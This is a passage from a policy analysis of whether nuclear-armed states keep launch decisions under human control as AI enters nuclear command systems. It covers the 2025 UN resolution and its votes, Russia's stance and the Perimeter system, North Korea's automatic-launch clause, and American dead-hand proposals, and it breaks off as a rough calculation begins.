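| Russia | National report to the NPT conference, 2026 | "decisive human involvement and judgment" | Nuclear weapons in general, as existing practice |
| United States | National report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "in all cases" | Informing and executing decisions to start or end nuclear use |
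| India | UN disarmament committee, 19 October 2026 | "should be taken by humans" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

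## Why nuclear powers would not support the UN resolution

In July 2025 Mexico began consulting other governments about a UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta joined it as main sponsors, and the UN General Assembly's record of the draft lists ten more sponsors, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland. None of the sixteen has nuclear weapons. The General Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 as Resolution 80/23. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, although most had endorsed human control in some form.

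### What the Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly "demands" that humans keep "control and oversight" of NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. The demand is not legally binding. The Assembly also accepts that AI will be part of NC3 and does not ask any government to remove it.

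In the second paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies and doctrines that affirm and implement the principle that people will control these systems, which "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to report their actions to relevant international forums, but only voluntarily and without prejudice to national security. If "nuclear-weapon states" has its NPT meaning, these requests apply to the P5 and not to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, although the demand in the first paragraph has no such limit.

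The other two paragraphs are about further talks. One calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as notifications or hotlines, that help rivals understand each other's conduct. The other puts the subject on the Assembly's provisional agenda for 2026.

The preamble takes note of the Lima statement and urges "other similar explicit declarations". It quotes the P3 pledge but credits it only to France and Britain, leaving out the United States. It also warns that AI could malfunction, produce false outputs or leave leaders less time to act.

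### How states voted

The First Committee, which handles disarmament for the General Assembly, approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. The full General Assembly adopted the resolution a month later by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, with the Central African Republic joining the opponents (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025).

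Two of the nine nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, do not appear among the states that explained their votes in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text says too little about AI's potential benefits |
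| Russia | Against | The initiative is premature |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None recorded |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers' reasons, according to RSIS |
| India | Abstained | Key concepts are not agreed; AI might improve NC3 |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text omits risks outside NC3 and ignores differences between nuclear-armed states |

### Objections to the text

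The P3 jointly explained their opposition to the draft in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). Their only stated reason was that the draft "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence, they repeated their own pledge on human control.

The complaint has some merit. The only preamble paragraph on AI's benefits mainly covers its use in verifying and supporting disarmament, and does not mention early warning. But Australia and Switzerland made much the same complaint and voted for the resolution. Australia did so even though it relies on American nuclear protection, so the alliance did not oblige it to vote no. Japan, which relies on the same protection, also wanted more balance between risks and opportunities, and abstained. Thin treatment of AI's benefits might justify an abstention, but it seems a weak reason to vote against a principle that the P3 say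 they hold.

The resolution's scope may have mattered more, because it covers NC3 as a whole, while the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software that sorts sensor data or routes messages would presumably need human control and oversight too, and the resolution defines neither term. India's delegate raised this problem in the First Committee, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). The delegate said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI in NC3 involves concepts on which "there is a lack of common understanding". Switzerland, a supporter, also regretted that the text did not address what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons.

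Scope is a better explanation for China and India than for the P3, whose own pledge is nearly as broad as the resolution, though limited to "critical" actions. None of the three P3 governments complained about scope, and they could have voted yes while stating a narrow interpretation. Australia came close to doing this in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), also an automatic transcript, where its delegate described the draft as a signal about human control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

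The resolution's language on disarmament may be another obstacle. The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appears in each of the first three operative paragraphs, and the preamble says that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament. The P3 readily object to disarmament language they dislike. In the same joint statement, they criticised four other drafts for mentioning the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which they reject. Mexico's draft does not mention that treaty, and the P3 did not criticise its disarmament language.

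Mexico would have found it hard to drop this language, because many of the resolution's supporters worry that rules for controlling nuclear weapons could make the weapons seem acceptable. Zimbabwe (2025) explained that it had voted yes "not as a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons". Egypt also voted yes, but regretted that the draft's disarmament language had been weakened so much during the consultations. Removing the rest of that language might have won over a few nuclear powers, but the resolution would probably have lost some of its 118 votes.

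The request to publish doctrines affects countries differently. The United States and Britain had already published policies on human control, so they had little more to disclose unless others pressed them on how those policies work in practice. Pakistan and China disclose less. According to RSIS's summary, Pakistan complained that the draft overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage NC3 and what they tell the public about it. The day before the committee vote, China's delegate rejected "uniform standards" for nuclear transparency and said that each country should take transparency measures voluntarily and according to its own conditions. He was explaining China's vote on a resolution sponsored by Japan, but his argument applies equally to Mexico's.

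### American opposition to AI governance at the UN

Klare connects the American vote to President Trump's call for "global dominance" in AI and to the administration's dislike of international controls. The evidence is indirect. The American delegation warned that year of a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", but it was explaining its vote against a separate resolution on military AI in general. On Mexico's draft, it referred other countries to the joint P3 statement, which does not mention global governance.

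The same attitude probably had some influence on the vote about AI in nuclear weapons, and the administration has not softened since. *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology outlet CNews, reports that the American representative at the Security Council in September 2026 again opposed global management of AI and the shifting of responsibility to international organisations. But this attitude can't explain why Britain and France voted no, since neither opposed the general resolution on military AI or abstained on it.

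The United States also objected on procedural grounds. Its delegate asked sponsors to bring their nuclear resolutions back every two or three years instead of annually, to avoid repeating "the same contentious votes". Mexico, however, was adding a new resolution and asking for another discussion the following year.

The votes on individual paragraphs also suggest that opponents cared about how the text portrayed AI and whether the UN would keep discussing it. The United States, Britain, France and Russia requested votes on the draft or parts of it, and states ended up voting separately on two paragraphs, the preamble's warning about AI's technical limitations and the decision to return to the subject in 2026. In the plenary, the first passed by 104 votes to 7 with 47 abstentions, and the second by 104 to 8 with 44. States did not vote separately on the demand for human control, but this is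 weak evidence because opponents could reject that demand by voting against the whole resolution.

RSIS thinks the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) similarly argues that they were avoiding future commitments that might constrain them. This explanation fits the P3's behaviour better than their own does. A government decides what its own pledge means and can reword it later, as the United States did in May 2026, but a demand from the Assembly would give other countries a separate text to judge that government by.

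### Mexico's case

Sponsors cannot explain their votes under the committee's rules, so Mexico made its case when it introduced the draft on 30 October. Its delegate said the draft would cost nothing and create no new mechanism or process. He presented the text as the product of proposals Mexico had received since July, and warned that inaction would increase the risk of catastrophe. After the vote, Egypt said that Mexico had made genuine attempts to find common ground and that the nuclear-weapon states had still "elected to turn their back".

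The draft was cautious. It contained no inspections or deadlines, let governments keep AI in their NC3 systems, and praised the pledges some of them had made. Mexico had a weaker answer to those who wanted to know what "control and oversight" would require, because the resolution leaves that to later talks. A government voting for it would have endorsed a demand before knowing how others would interpret it. Mexico could reply that the P3 had left their own pledge just as vague.

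### China's abstention

China and the United States had affirmed the same sentence in Lima. The United States voted against the resolution and China abstained, but China's abstention does not mean that it was backing away from what it had affirmed.

China more likely abstained because of the nuclear part of Mexico's draft than because of a general dislike of UN involvement in AI. It had argued for a leading UN role at the Geneva talks in 2024, and in September 2026 its Security Council representative called for limits on AI and close cooperation, according to CNews. But publishing doctrine and accepting oversight of all NC3 systems would go well beyond what Xi affirmed in Lima. China had also stayed out of the broader Seoul Blueprint.

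China may also have preferred abstaining to voting no because most of the resolution's supporters were developing countries whose goodwill it wants. Abstaining let it avoid opposing them without taking on any commitment, while the P3 and Russia drew the criticism. We can't infer from this how firmly China holds to the Lima principle, since it could have abstained however sincere it was in Lima.

### Small groups and universal forums

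One could conclude that nuclear powers can agree on human control among themselves but not in a forum open to every country. Russia argued for something similar when it said such discussions should take place primarily among states with nuclear weapons. The Lima statement and the P3 working paper support the idea, since two or three governments wrote each.

However, restricting the discussion to nuclear powers has not produced a joint pledge from the P5, and a larger forum has not always deterred the P3. In Seoul, the P3 and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint alongside countries without nuclear weapons. Published accounts of the 2026 NPT conference name only Russia as objecting to the AI language.

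The procedure for agreeing a text seems to matter more than the number of countries involved. Either president could have blocked the Lima sentence, so it contained only what both would accept. The NPT conference works by consensus, so any member could block a text, and the human-control language was not adopted. The General Assembly decides by majority vote, so Mexico could pass its resolution without any nuclear-armed state, but it needed the support of countries that wanted disarmament language and published doctrines. Its text was therefore broader than Lima's and had no support from the governments whose weapons it concerned.

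The 2025 vote therefore did not test whether nuclear powers would support the narrow principle at the UN. A better test would be a resolution that only repeated the Lima sentence and invited other nuclear-armed states to affirm it. The United States and China would find it awkward to oppose their own words, and India's delegate had already said nearly the same thing. Russia might still object, and some countries might see the resolution as approving nuclear weapons under human command.

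The Assembly put the subject on its provisional agenda, so the sponsors could try again in autumn 2026. By 27 October the First Committee was voting on nuclear texts, and it adopted Japan's annual disarmament resolution by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reported. It is unclear whether Mexico and its partners introduced a successor to Resolution 80/23 and, if they did, how the nuclear powers voted. Another Assembly committee passed a Russian-sponsored AI resolution that autumn by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, but that resolution explicitly excludes military uses.

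## Russia's absence from the pledges

Russian diplomats say little about nuclear weapons when they discuss military AI. Their clearest statement so far seems to be the line about "decisive human involvement and judgment" in Russia's report to the 2026 NPT conference, but that line describes current practice without committing Russia to continue it. Two longer Russian documents on military AI give some idea of what Russia means by human control, although neither mentions the decision to use nuclear weapons.

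### What Russia means by human control

In 2025 Russia sent the UN Secretary-General its views on military AI. It called human control over AI weapons "an important constraint" and wanted "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to be able to change what a weapon is doing or switch it off. This wording does not require people to be in charge of the upper-level control system, although they might be.

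Russia also wants each government to choose its own form of control, which need not be direct. Its list of acceptable methods includes making a system more reliable, restricting its targets, limiting where and for how long it operates, testing it in realistic conditions and supervising its manufacture. By this standard, a weapon that engineers had tested well and restricted to certain targets could count as being under human control even if nobody approved the attack. Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which Pakistan has used about nuclear weapons, saying it has no basis in law and politicises the discussion.

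These views may not apply to nuclear weapons. The submission covers AI weapons in general, and the benefits it describes, such as fewer accidental strikes on civilians, relate to conventional war. The word "decisive" in the NPT report also sounds stricter than anything in the submission. But Russia has not said whether nuclear weapons need stricter control, so other governments can't tell which standard it applies to nuclear weapons.

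One argument in Russia's submission is that AI reduces harm caused by an operator's "mental or physical state, moral, religious, ethical attitudes". This would be alarming if it did apply to nuclear launch, because those attitudes might lead a member of a launch crew to refuse an order.

In June 2026 the Russian Federation (2026) repeated most of these positions in a working paper on how the UN should handle military AI. It argued that states have not agreed on what "AI" means, and that it would be premature to discuss restrictions on AI weapons before they do. Russia had also called Mexico's initiative premature when it explained its vote against Resolution 80/23. The lack of an agreed definition is a less convincing objection for nuclear launch decisions, because a government can promise, without defining AI, that a person will make them. The Lima sentence, for example, does not mention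 AI.

Russia's choice of forum is also inconsistent. It wanted nuclear-armed states to be the main participants in talks on AI in NC3, yet in the working paper it condemns forums with limited membership and recommends the UN Disarmament Commission because every UN member state belongs to it. Perhaps Russia sees nuclear weapons as a special case. In the paper, Russia also insists on consensus, which would let it block any text it disliked.

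Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov was asked at a Moscow conference whether Russia could ensure nuclear security in an era of AI competition. He said Russia's advances in nuclear deterrence would keep it secure for decades, even in an era dominated by AI, according to Reuters' *Russia has nuclear advances for an AI era*. His answer does not amount to a pledge to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control.

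### How Perimeter works

Soviet engineers built the Perimeter system in case an attack killed the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. Pranay Vaddi mentions it in the ChinaTalk interview to show that concern about machines in nuclear decisions is not new. Most public knowledge of the system comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, and from two Americans. Bruce Blair described it in the New York Times in 1993, and the journalist David Hoffman described it at greater length in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. Both Americans relied partly on Yarynich, so the three accounts are not fully independent.

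They agree on the main steps:

1. During a crisis, the leadership switches the system on. It lies mostly dormant in peacetime.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on the country's territory, such as flashes of light, ground tremors, radiation and sudden changes in air pressure.
3. The system checks whether its communication links to the General Staff, the top military command, still work. If they do, the leaders are presumably alive and can make the decision themselves.
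4. If the sensors have detected explosions and the links are dead, the authority to launch passes to a small duty crew in a deep bunker.
5. The crew fires command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. They fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter is. Yarynich described a system that could not launch without its crew. He thought it made nuclear war less likely because it gave leaders less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. A leader could switch it on and wait, confident that Russia would retaliate even if he died. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but decided to keep people in the system. Blair also described a crew, but he called Perimeter a doomsday machine and stressed how far the launch process could go without the country's leaders.

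Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, went further, telling American interviewers in the early 1990s that light, radiation and pressure sensors could trigger a launch automatically. He may have been describing the version that Hoffman says planners rejected, or a setting that Yarynich did not know about or did not discuss.

The crew's instructions matter as much as whether there is a crew. Officers in a sealed bunker could not check the sensors themselves. If their orders are to fire whenever the conditions are met, they do little more than relay a signal, although they could still refuse. If they are allowed to use judgement, a handful of fairly junior officers would be deciding whether to fight a nuclear war.

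Perimeter with a crew is probably compatible with the Lima statement, since a leader decides to switch it on and officers decide to fire the command rockets. It is a form of pre-delegation that takes effect only when machines report that certain conditions have been met. The P3 wording would be harder for Russia to accept because it covers "informing and executing" decisions. Sensors inform the crew, and the command rockets may send launch orders straight to missiles without involving the officers who look after them. A fully automatic Perimeter would break the P3 pledge. Whether it would also break the Lima principle depends on whether switching on the system counts as deciding to use nuclear weapons.

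Russia has confirmed that Perimeter survived the Cold War. Sergei Karakayev, commander of the missile forces, said in 2011 that it existed and was on duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said it still worked and that Russia had improved it. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in July 2025 during an online quarrel with Donald Trump. None of them said whether the system still needs a crew, and it is not publicly known whether Russia has added AI to it.

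### The talks before Shenzhen

In November 2026 Russia had a chance to endorse the principle in a small group without Britain or France. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin were expected in Shenzhen, China, on 18 and 19 November for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and their officials spent several weeks negotiating an agenda for a three-way meeting. On 11 November the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that the talks were focusing on AI in nuclear command and control.

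Diário de Notícias' *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA* gives the fullest summary of that report. The officials had discussed a commitment to keep decisions on nuclear use under human control and a joint statement against nuclear war. The subject seems to have become a higher priority because other subjects had been dropped. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) reports that the negotiators were no longer discussing the war in Ukraine or North Korea's nuclear weapons. China opposed talks on limiting the three arsenals and suggested discussing nuclear transparency instead, which is surprising given how little it discloses about its own forces.

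A source quoted in Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026) said that negotiators were focusing on areas where China, Russia and the US could agree, above all the role of AI in nuclear command. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so Moscow was evidently comfortable with the story circulating, but that does not mean it accepted the proposal. Diário de Notícias describes Russia as more cautious than China about formal limits on AI in nuclear systems. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* adds that such limits could restrict Russia's military freedom of action, but names no Russian official who said so. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said only that "a broad range of issues is possible".

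The governments also disagreed about the format of the leaders' talks. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Vedomosti, Beijing wanted each leader to read a prepared statement, while the Trump administration wanted a freer discussion. The Chinese format would have left the leaders little room to settle an unresolved sentence during the meeting.

### What the three leaders signed up to

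Trump, Xi and Putin met on 19 November for about 70 minutes. Their statement, published in full in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers UN reform, supplies of refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI or human control.

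The text of the peace declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin does not include a pledge of closer cooperation on AI, though Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that they made one, and they may have discussed it. Both Xinhua and the Kremlin released the text, according to The Asian Age's *Trump, Xi, Putin Agree on ‘Peace Declaration’*. The American treasury secretary announced an understanding on human involvement in military decisions that month, but it was between Trump and Xi alone.

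The declaration's nuclear point is modest. All three countries had already endorsed its first half in the P5 statement of January 2022, and the promised dialogue has no start date. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that Putin conceded that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. A sentence on human control would have bound Russia no more tightly than the rest of the text, so it is hard to see why it was left out.

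The public evidence does not show who left out the sentence on human control. Russia is the obvious suspect because the United States and China had affirmed a similar sentence two years earlier. Reports of Russian caution strengthen that suspicion, but they rest on unnamed sources. The Trump administration may not have wanted to repeat a line that Biden negotiated. China may have preferred to keep AI for its talks with the United States, where it could expect more in return. The officials may also have run out of time, or the newspaper's sources may have exaggerated how far the idea had got.

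The planned dialogue could return to the subject of human control. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* proposes that the three countries begin by notifying each other before missile launches. Russia already has agreements to do this with both the United States and China, but the United States and China have none with each other. The article also recommends that China set up a round-the-clock centre for crisis messages, like those in the United States and Russia. These confidence-building measures have little to do with AI, but they would give the three governments a regular channel for raising human control.

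### Four explanations and a simpler one

Russia had little chance to join several of the existing Western-led texts. It was not invited to the 2024 military AI summit in Seoul, according to GZERO Media, and the P3 paper of 2022 condemned its invasion of Ukraine. Russia's June working paper calls the military AI summits "destructive" and argues that standards for "responsible" AI let one group of countries do as it likes while holding back others.

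Western leadership explains Russia's absence from the P3 and Seoul texts well enough, but it does not explain why Russia voted against a resolution led by Mexico or objected to AI language at an NPT conference with a Vietnamese president. Shenzhen was an even better test, because China was the host and Russia took part as an equal. If Western leadership had been the only obstacle, a pledge should have been possible there.

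New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Its expiry may help explain Russia's continued absence from the pledges, but it cannot be the original cause, because Russia had already stayed out of the P3 pledge in 2022, while the treaty was in force. Ryabkov said after the NPT conference that the conditions for a serious strategic dialogue did not exist, and a government that thinks so may see no reason to give its rival a diplomatic success.

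Russia also makes nuclear commitments when relations are poor, if they suit it. In September 2025 Putin offered to preserve the New START limits after the treaty expired, and a Russian diplomat promoted the offer at the UN (Vorontsov, 2025, *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*). ECFR notes that Moscow and Washington still carry out several risk-reduction measures from the Cold War. Poor relations make a pledge less likely, but they have not stopped all cooperation.

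Russian leaders may want to keep an automatic or nearly automatic means of retaliation in case a decapitation strike kills them. *Chapter 2. Nuclear Weapons*, from the Moscow research institute PIR Center, presents this as a benefit of AI in NC3, which could strengthen deterrence by "making nuclear retaliation inevitable". The chapter also notes that AI improves targeting for attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces, so it could also increase the fear of a first strike. ChinaTalk's introduction to its interview claims that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. Russia depends more on land-based missiles, which are easier to find than submarines, so it risks losing more of its forces if an order to retaliate arrives late.

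Russia could probably affirm the Lima sentence without changing Perimeter, provided the system still has a crew, which weakens this explanation. Fear of decapitation would be a much better reason to reject the P3 wording. It would also explain why Russia might refuse the Lima sentence if Perimeter is more automatic than Yarynich believed, or if Russian planners want to be free to make it so.

Uncertainty about Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, may be useful to Moscow. American planners have less reason to try killing Russia's leaders if they can't be sure that doing so would prevent retaliation, and a human-control pledge might slightly reduce that uncertainty. Medvedev's allusion to the Dead Hand shows that at least one senior Russian finds the system useful as a threat.

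Ambiguity could also be a bargaining chip, as Sethi and Samudra suggest for the nuclear-armed states in general. Russia could withhold a pledge until it received something in exchange, such as limits on American missile defences, but there is no public sign that it has said what it wants. It also gave up some of the ambiguity without getting anything in return when it told the NPT conference that human involvement was decisive.

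A simpler possibility is that Russia objects to limits on military AI in general, more than to limits on nuclear weapons in particular. It voted against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. In its *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the Russian Foreign Ministry accused the second resolution of pursuing an "unacceptable goal." Klare reports that Russia also opposed the general resolution on military AI in 2025. Russian diplomats may fear that a rule about nuclear launch decisions would set a precedent for rules about drones, which matter far more to Russia's war in Ukraine.

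Resistance to limits fits Russia's behaviour in more forums than any other explanation. It explains Shenzhen less well, because Russia accepts human control in principle and objects mainly when others define it, and the Lima sentence leaves "control" undefined. Together with Russia's dislike of Western-led formats, resistance to limits probably accounts for most of its public record. Fear of decapitation may still matter more in private, since the people who worry about it are unlikely to publish their reasons.

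Russia's future choices could help to separate these motives.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Western-led formats | Russia makes a pledge with China or in another forum it considers fair | It refuses the same sentence in a forum it helped design |
| Collapse of arms control | A pledge follows regular talks or a successor to New START | Talks resume and produce other measures, but Russia still refuses this one |
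| Fear of decapitation | Russia asks for an exception in case its leaders are dead or cut off | It accepts the P3 wording, including "executing", without exceptions |
| Value of ambiguity | Russia offers a pledge in return for a concession, or refuses to discuss Perimeter while agreeing to other openness | It makes a clear pledge and asks for nothing |
| Resistance to limits on military AI | Russia accepts a nuclear sentence once it has a guarantee that no rules for other weapons will follow | It accepts limits on autonomous weapons but still refuses a nuclear pledge |

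If the officials preparing for Shenzhen exchanged drafts on human control, those drafts would be some of the most useful evidence, because the changes Moscow requested would show whether it objected to the word "human", to the mention of AI or to something else.

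## Why rulers keep the launch decision and when they would automate it

A nuclear-armed state needs its weapons to fire whenever its leaders order it and never otherwise. Narang (2020) credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the always/never problem. It is hard to solve because measures that help meet one requirement often make the other harder to meet. If a missile needs a code from the capital, a rogue officer can't fire it, but neither can a loyal one after an attack has destroyed the capital. If officers have the code in advance, they can still fire after such an attack, but a rogue officer can also fire without orders.

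Feaver also distinguished between assertive and delegative control. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the ability to launch for as long as they can, which favours "never". Under delegative control, they pass it down to military commanders, which favours "always". In a podcast from IST, a technology policy institute, Narang objects that these are two ends of a spectrum. Every state hands over the ability to launch at some point, whoever has the authority, so states differ mainly in how early they do it. Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Out of the Loop* (2025) that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated the authority to launch in some circumstances.

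Letting a machine launch nuclear weapons on its own is an extreme form of delegation. The machine would not hesitate or desert, which helps ensure that the weapons always launch when they are supposed to. But a faulty sensor could make it fire when nobody had given an order.

### Why any ruler would want to keep the decision

Anyone who can launch nuclear weapons can start a war that the ruler then has to fight, so a ruler who gives a general or a machine that ability gives up part of his power. He also weakens his diplomacy. Foreign governments will make concessions in return for his restraint only if they believe he can prevent a launch, and they will doubt that if someone else can launch without him. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) observe in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that political leaders are often unwilling to give up personal control of crucial decisions. Elected presidents and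 dictators share this interest in keeping control, which could explain why rival governments find the Lima principle easy to accept.

Autocrats who fear a coup have another reason to keep the launch decision to themselves. They often "coup-proof" their armed forces, for example by splitting commands between rivals or promoting loyal officers over able ones, so that no group can overthrow them. Officers who could fire nuclear weapons would be especially hard to arrest or dismiss, so it makes sense to keep the codes, or the warheads themselves, away from them.

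There is little direct evidence that rulers reason this way. Arceneaux's *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (2021) comes closest. It explains command arrangements by the interaction of a stronger neighbour, domestic threats to the regime and the independence of the military. But its evidence comes from India, Pakistan and Britain, none of which is a personal dictatorship, though Pakistan's army has often ruled the country. China's long preference for strict central control is consistent with a party that fears either its own generals or accidents.

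Fear of a coup can also be a reason to automate. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, suggest that a regime worried about its military elite might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. The ruler would then depend on the engineers who maintain the system, but would have fewer people to watch for signs of a conspiracy.

These two arguments concern different parts of the launch process. A ruler who distrusts his officers has good reason to replace launch crews with software that obeys only him, but no reason to let it make the launch decision for him. Fear of a coup therefore gives him a reason to accept the Lima statement but reject the broader P3 pledge.

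### North Korea's automatic clause

A ruler who expects his enemies to kill him wants retaliation that does not depend on his being alive. If his enemies expect it, they have less reason to attack him. He has to tell them about it in advance, because the retaliation itself would do nothing for him once he was dead.

North Korea's parliament unanimously passed a law on nuclear forces on 8 September 2022, according to IFANS's *DPRK’s Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*. The law confirms that Kim Jong Un alone decides on nuclear use. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* reports that it also provides, for the first time, that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system, following an "operation plan decided in advance". The association reads this as a response to the threat of a decapitation strike, which South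 Korea and the United States have simulated in joint exercises.

The word "automatically" in North Korea's law could describe a launch by an officer with sealed orders as well as one by a computer. In The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N Korea nuclear*, the analyst Ankit Panda suggests that a senior official might have the job of authorising strikes if Kim were killed. If the law works this way, it delegates launch authority in advance, known as pre-delegation, and North Korea could still claim that a human makes the decision.

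The trigger in the North Korean clause is more worrying than the word "automatically". Perimeter is supposed to wait for nuclear explosions, but the North Korean clause applies as soon as an attack places command and control "in danger", and a conventional missile that hit a command bunker might do that. *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* quotes Chad O'Carroll, who founded the website NK News, as saying that the law was probably left vague to make American and South Korean planners hesitate over a wider range of actions. The article also cites analysts' warnings that delegating launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis could lead to a catastrophic miscalculation.

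Kim's law serves the two motives in sequence. While he is alive and in contact with his forces, only he may order a launch. If an attack threatens his control over them, they follow his plan.

Horowitz and colleagues expect this pattern to hold generally. They argue that the more a country doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the more willing it will be to accept the risks of automation. AI could increase these doubts even if nobody connects it to a nuclear weapon. Better analysis of sensor data might help an attacker find mobile missiles, and autonomous vessels might follow submarines, although a disarming strike would need to track all these targets in real time. A government could keep humans in control of its own nuclear decisions while its conventional forces pushed a rival towards automation.

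### The proposal for an American system

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both worked in nuclear education for the US Air Force, proposed in 2019 that the United States consider an automatic system too. Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* argues that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. Lowther and McGiffin considered three other remedies: building forces that could absorb a surprise attack, striking first when intelligence showed an imminent attack, and placing American missiles close enough to rivals to push them into arms control.

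Under Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option, the president would choose responses in advance. AI would detect an attack, choose the approved response that fitted it and direct the forces to carry it out. They acknowledged that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system itself would assess the attack and determine the response. They said their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions, whichever remedy the country chose.

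O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, argues that the new weapons don't change much. Hypersonic glide vehicles are harder to track than ordinary long-range missiles, but they are slower over long distances, so they give leaders more warning. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could reach Washington with little warning, but this was also true during the Cold War.

His other objection is that an enemy would feed false information to American sensors before a war and attack the sensors and communications once the war began. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, but a Go player can always see where the pieces are. An automatic launch system might have to decide whether a silent radar meant a nuclear attack, a conventional one or a broken cable. It would face the always/never problem again, because it could start a war by mistake if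 it treated silence as an attack, and might miss the decapitation strike it was built for if it ignored silence.

O'Brien prefers mobile command posts, duplicate communications and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight. He also mentions a letter of last resort, like the written instructions the British prime minister leaves aboard each missile submarine in case the government is destroyed. Each would help a country retaliate after an attack on its leadership without giving the decision to a machine.

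The United States had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, much like Perimeter's, but it feared accidents and never made them part of a dead-hand system, according to *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (Reiner and Wehsener, 2019). Reiner and Wehsener agree with Lowther and McGiffin that American command systems need modernising and that rivals are probably adding AI to theirs. Of the 99 American systems they could identify from public sources, they judged about 39 per cent to be plausible candidates for deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI. These systems do jobs such as signal processing and communications, which don't require a machine to make launch decisions.

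In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) complained that critics had misrepresented one of four options, and that they expected perfection from AI but not from people, who make mistakes under stress. That is fair, but an officer who makes a mistake usually has colleagues and a president above him who can correct it, and an automatic launch system would remove the president from that chain.

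Five years after their first article, Lowther and McGiffin proposed a more detailed design in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Soon after an election, the new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During a real attack, the system in manual mode would show the president the response chosen for the most similar attack. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary. The system would then match any attack to a response and authorise the launch. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and a person would intervene if they did not.

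They say this avoids giving AI the authority to decide, but in automatic mode the president would have decided only about a hypothetical attack, and software would judge whether a real one was happening and which scenario it most resembled. Requiring several algorithms to agree protects against a flaw in one of them, but less well against bad data that all of them receive. Automatic mode would break the American pledge to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", though manual mode could be compatible with it.

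### A rough calculation

A simple inequality shows when a self-interested ruler would automate the launch decision. It is only an illustration, and neither the formula nor the numbers come from a published source. He should automate only if:

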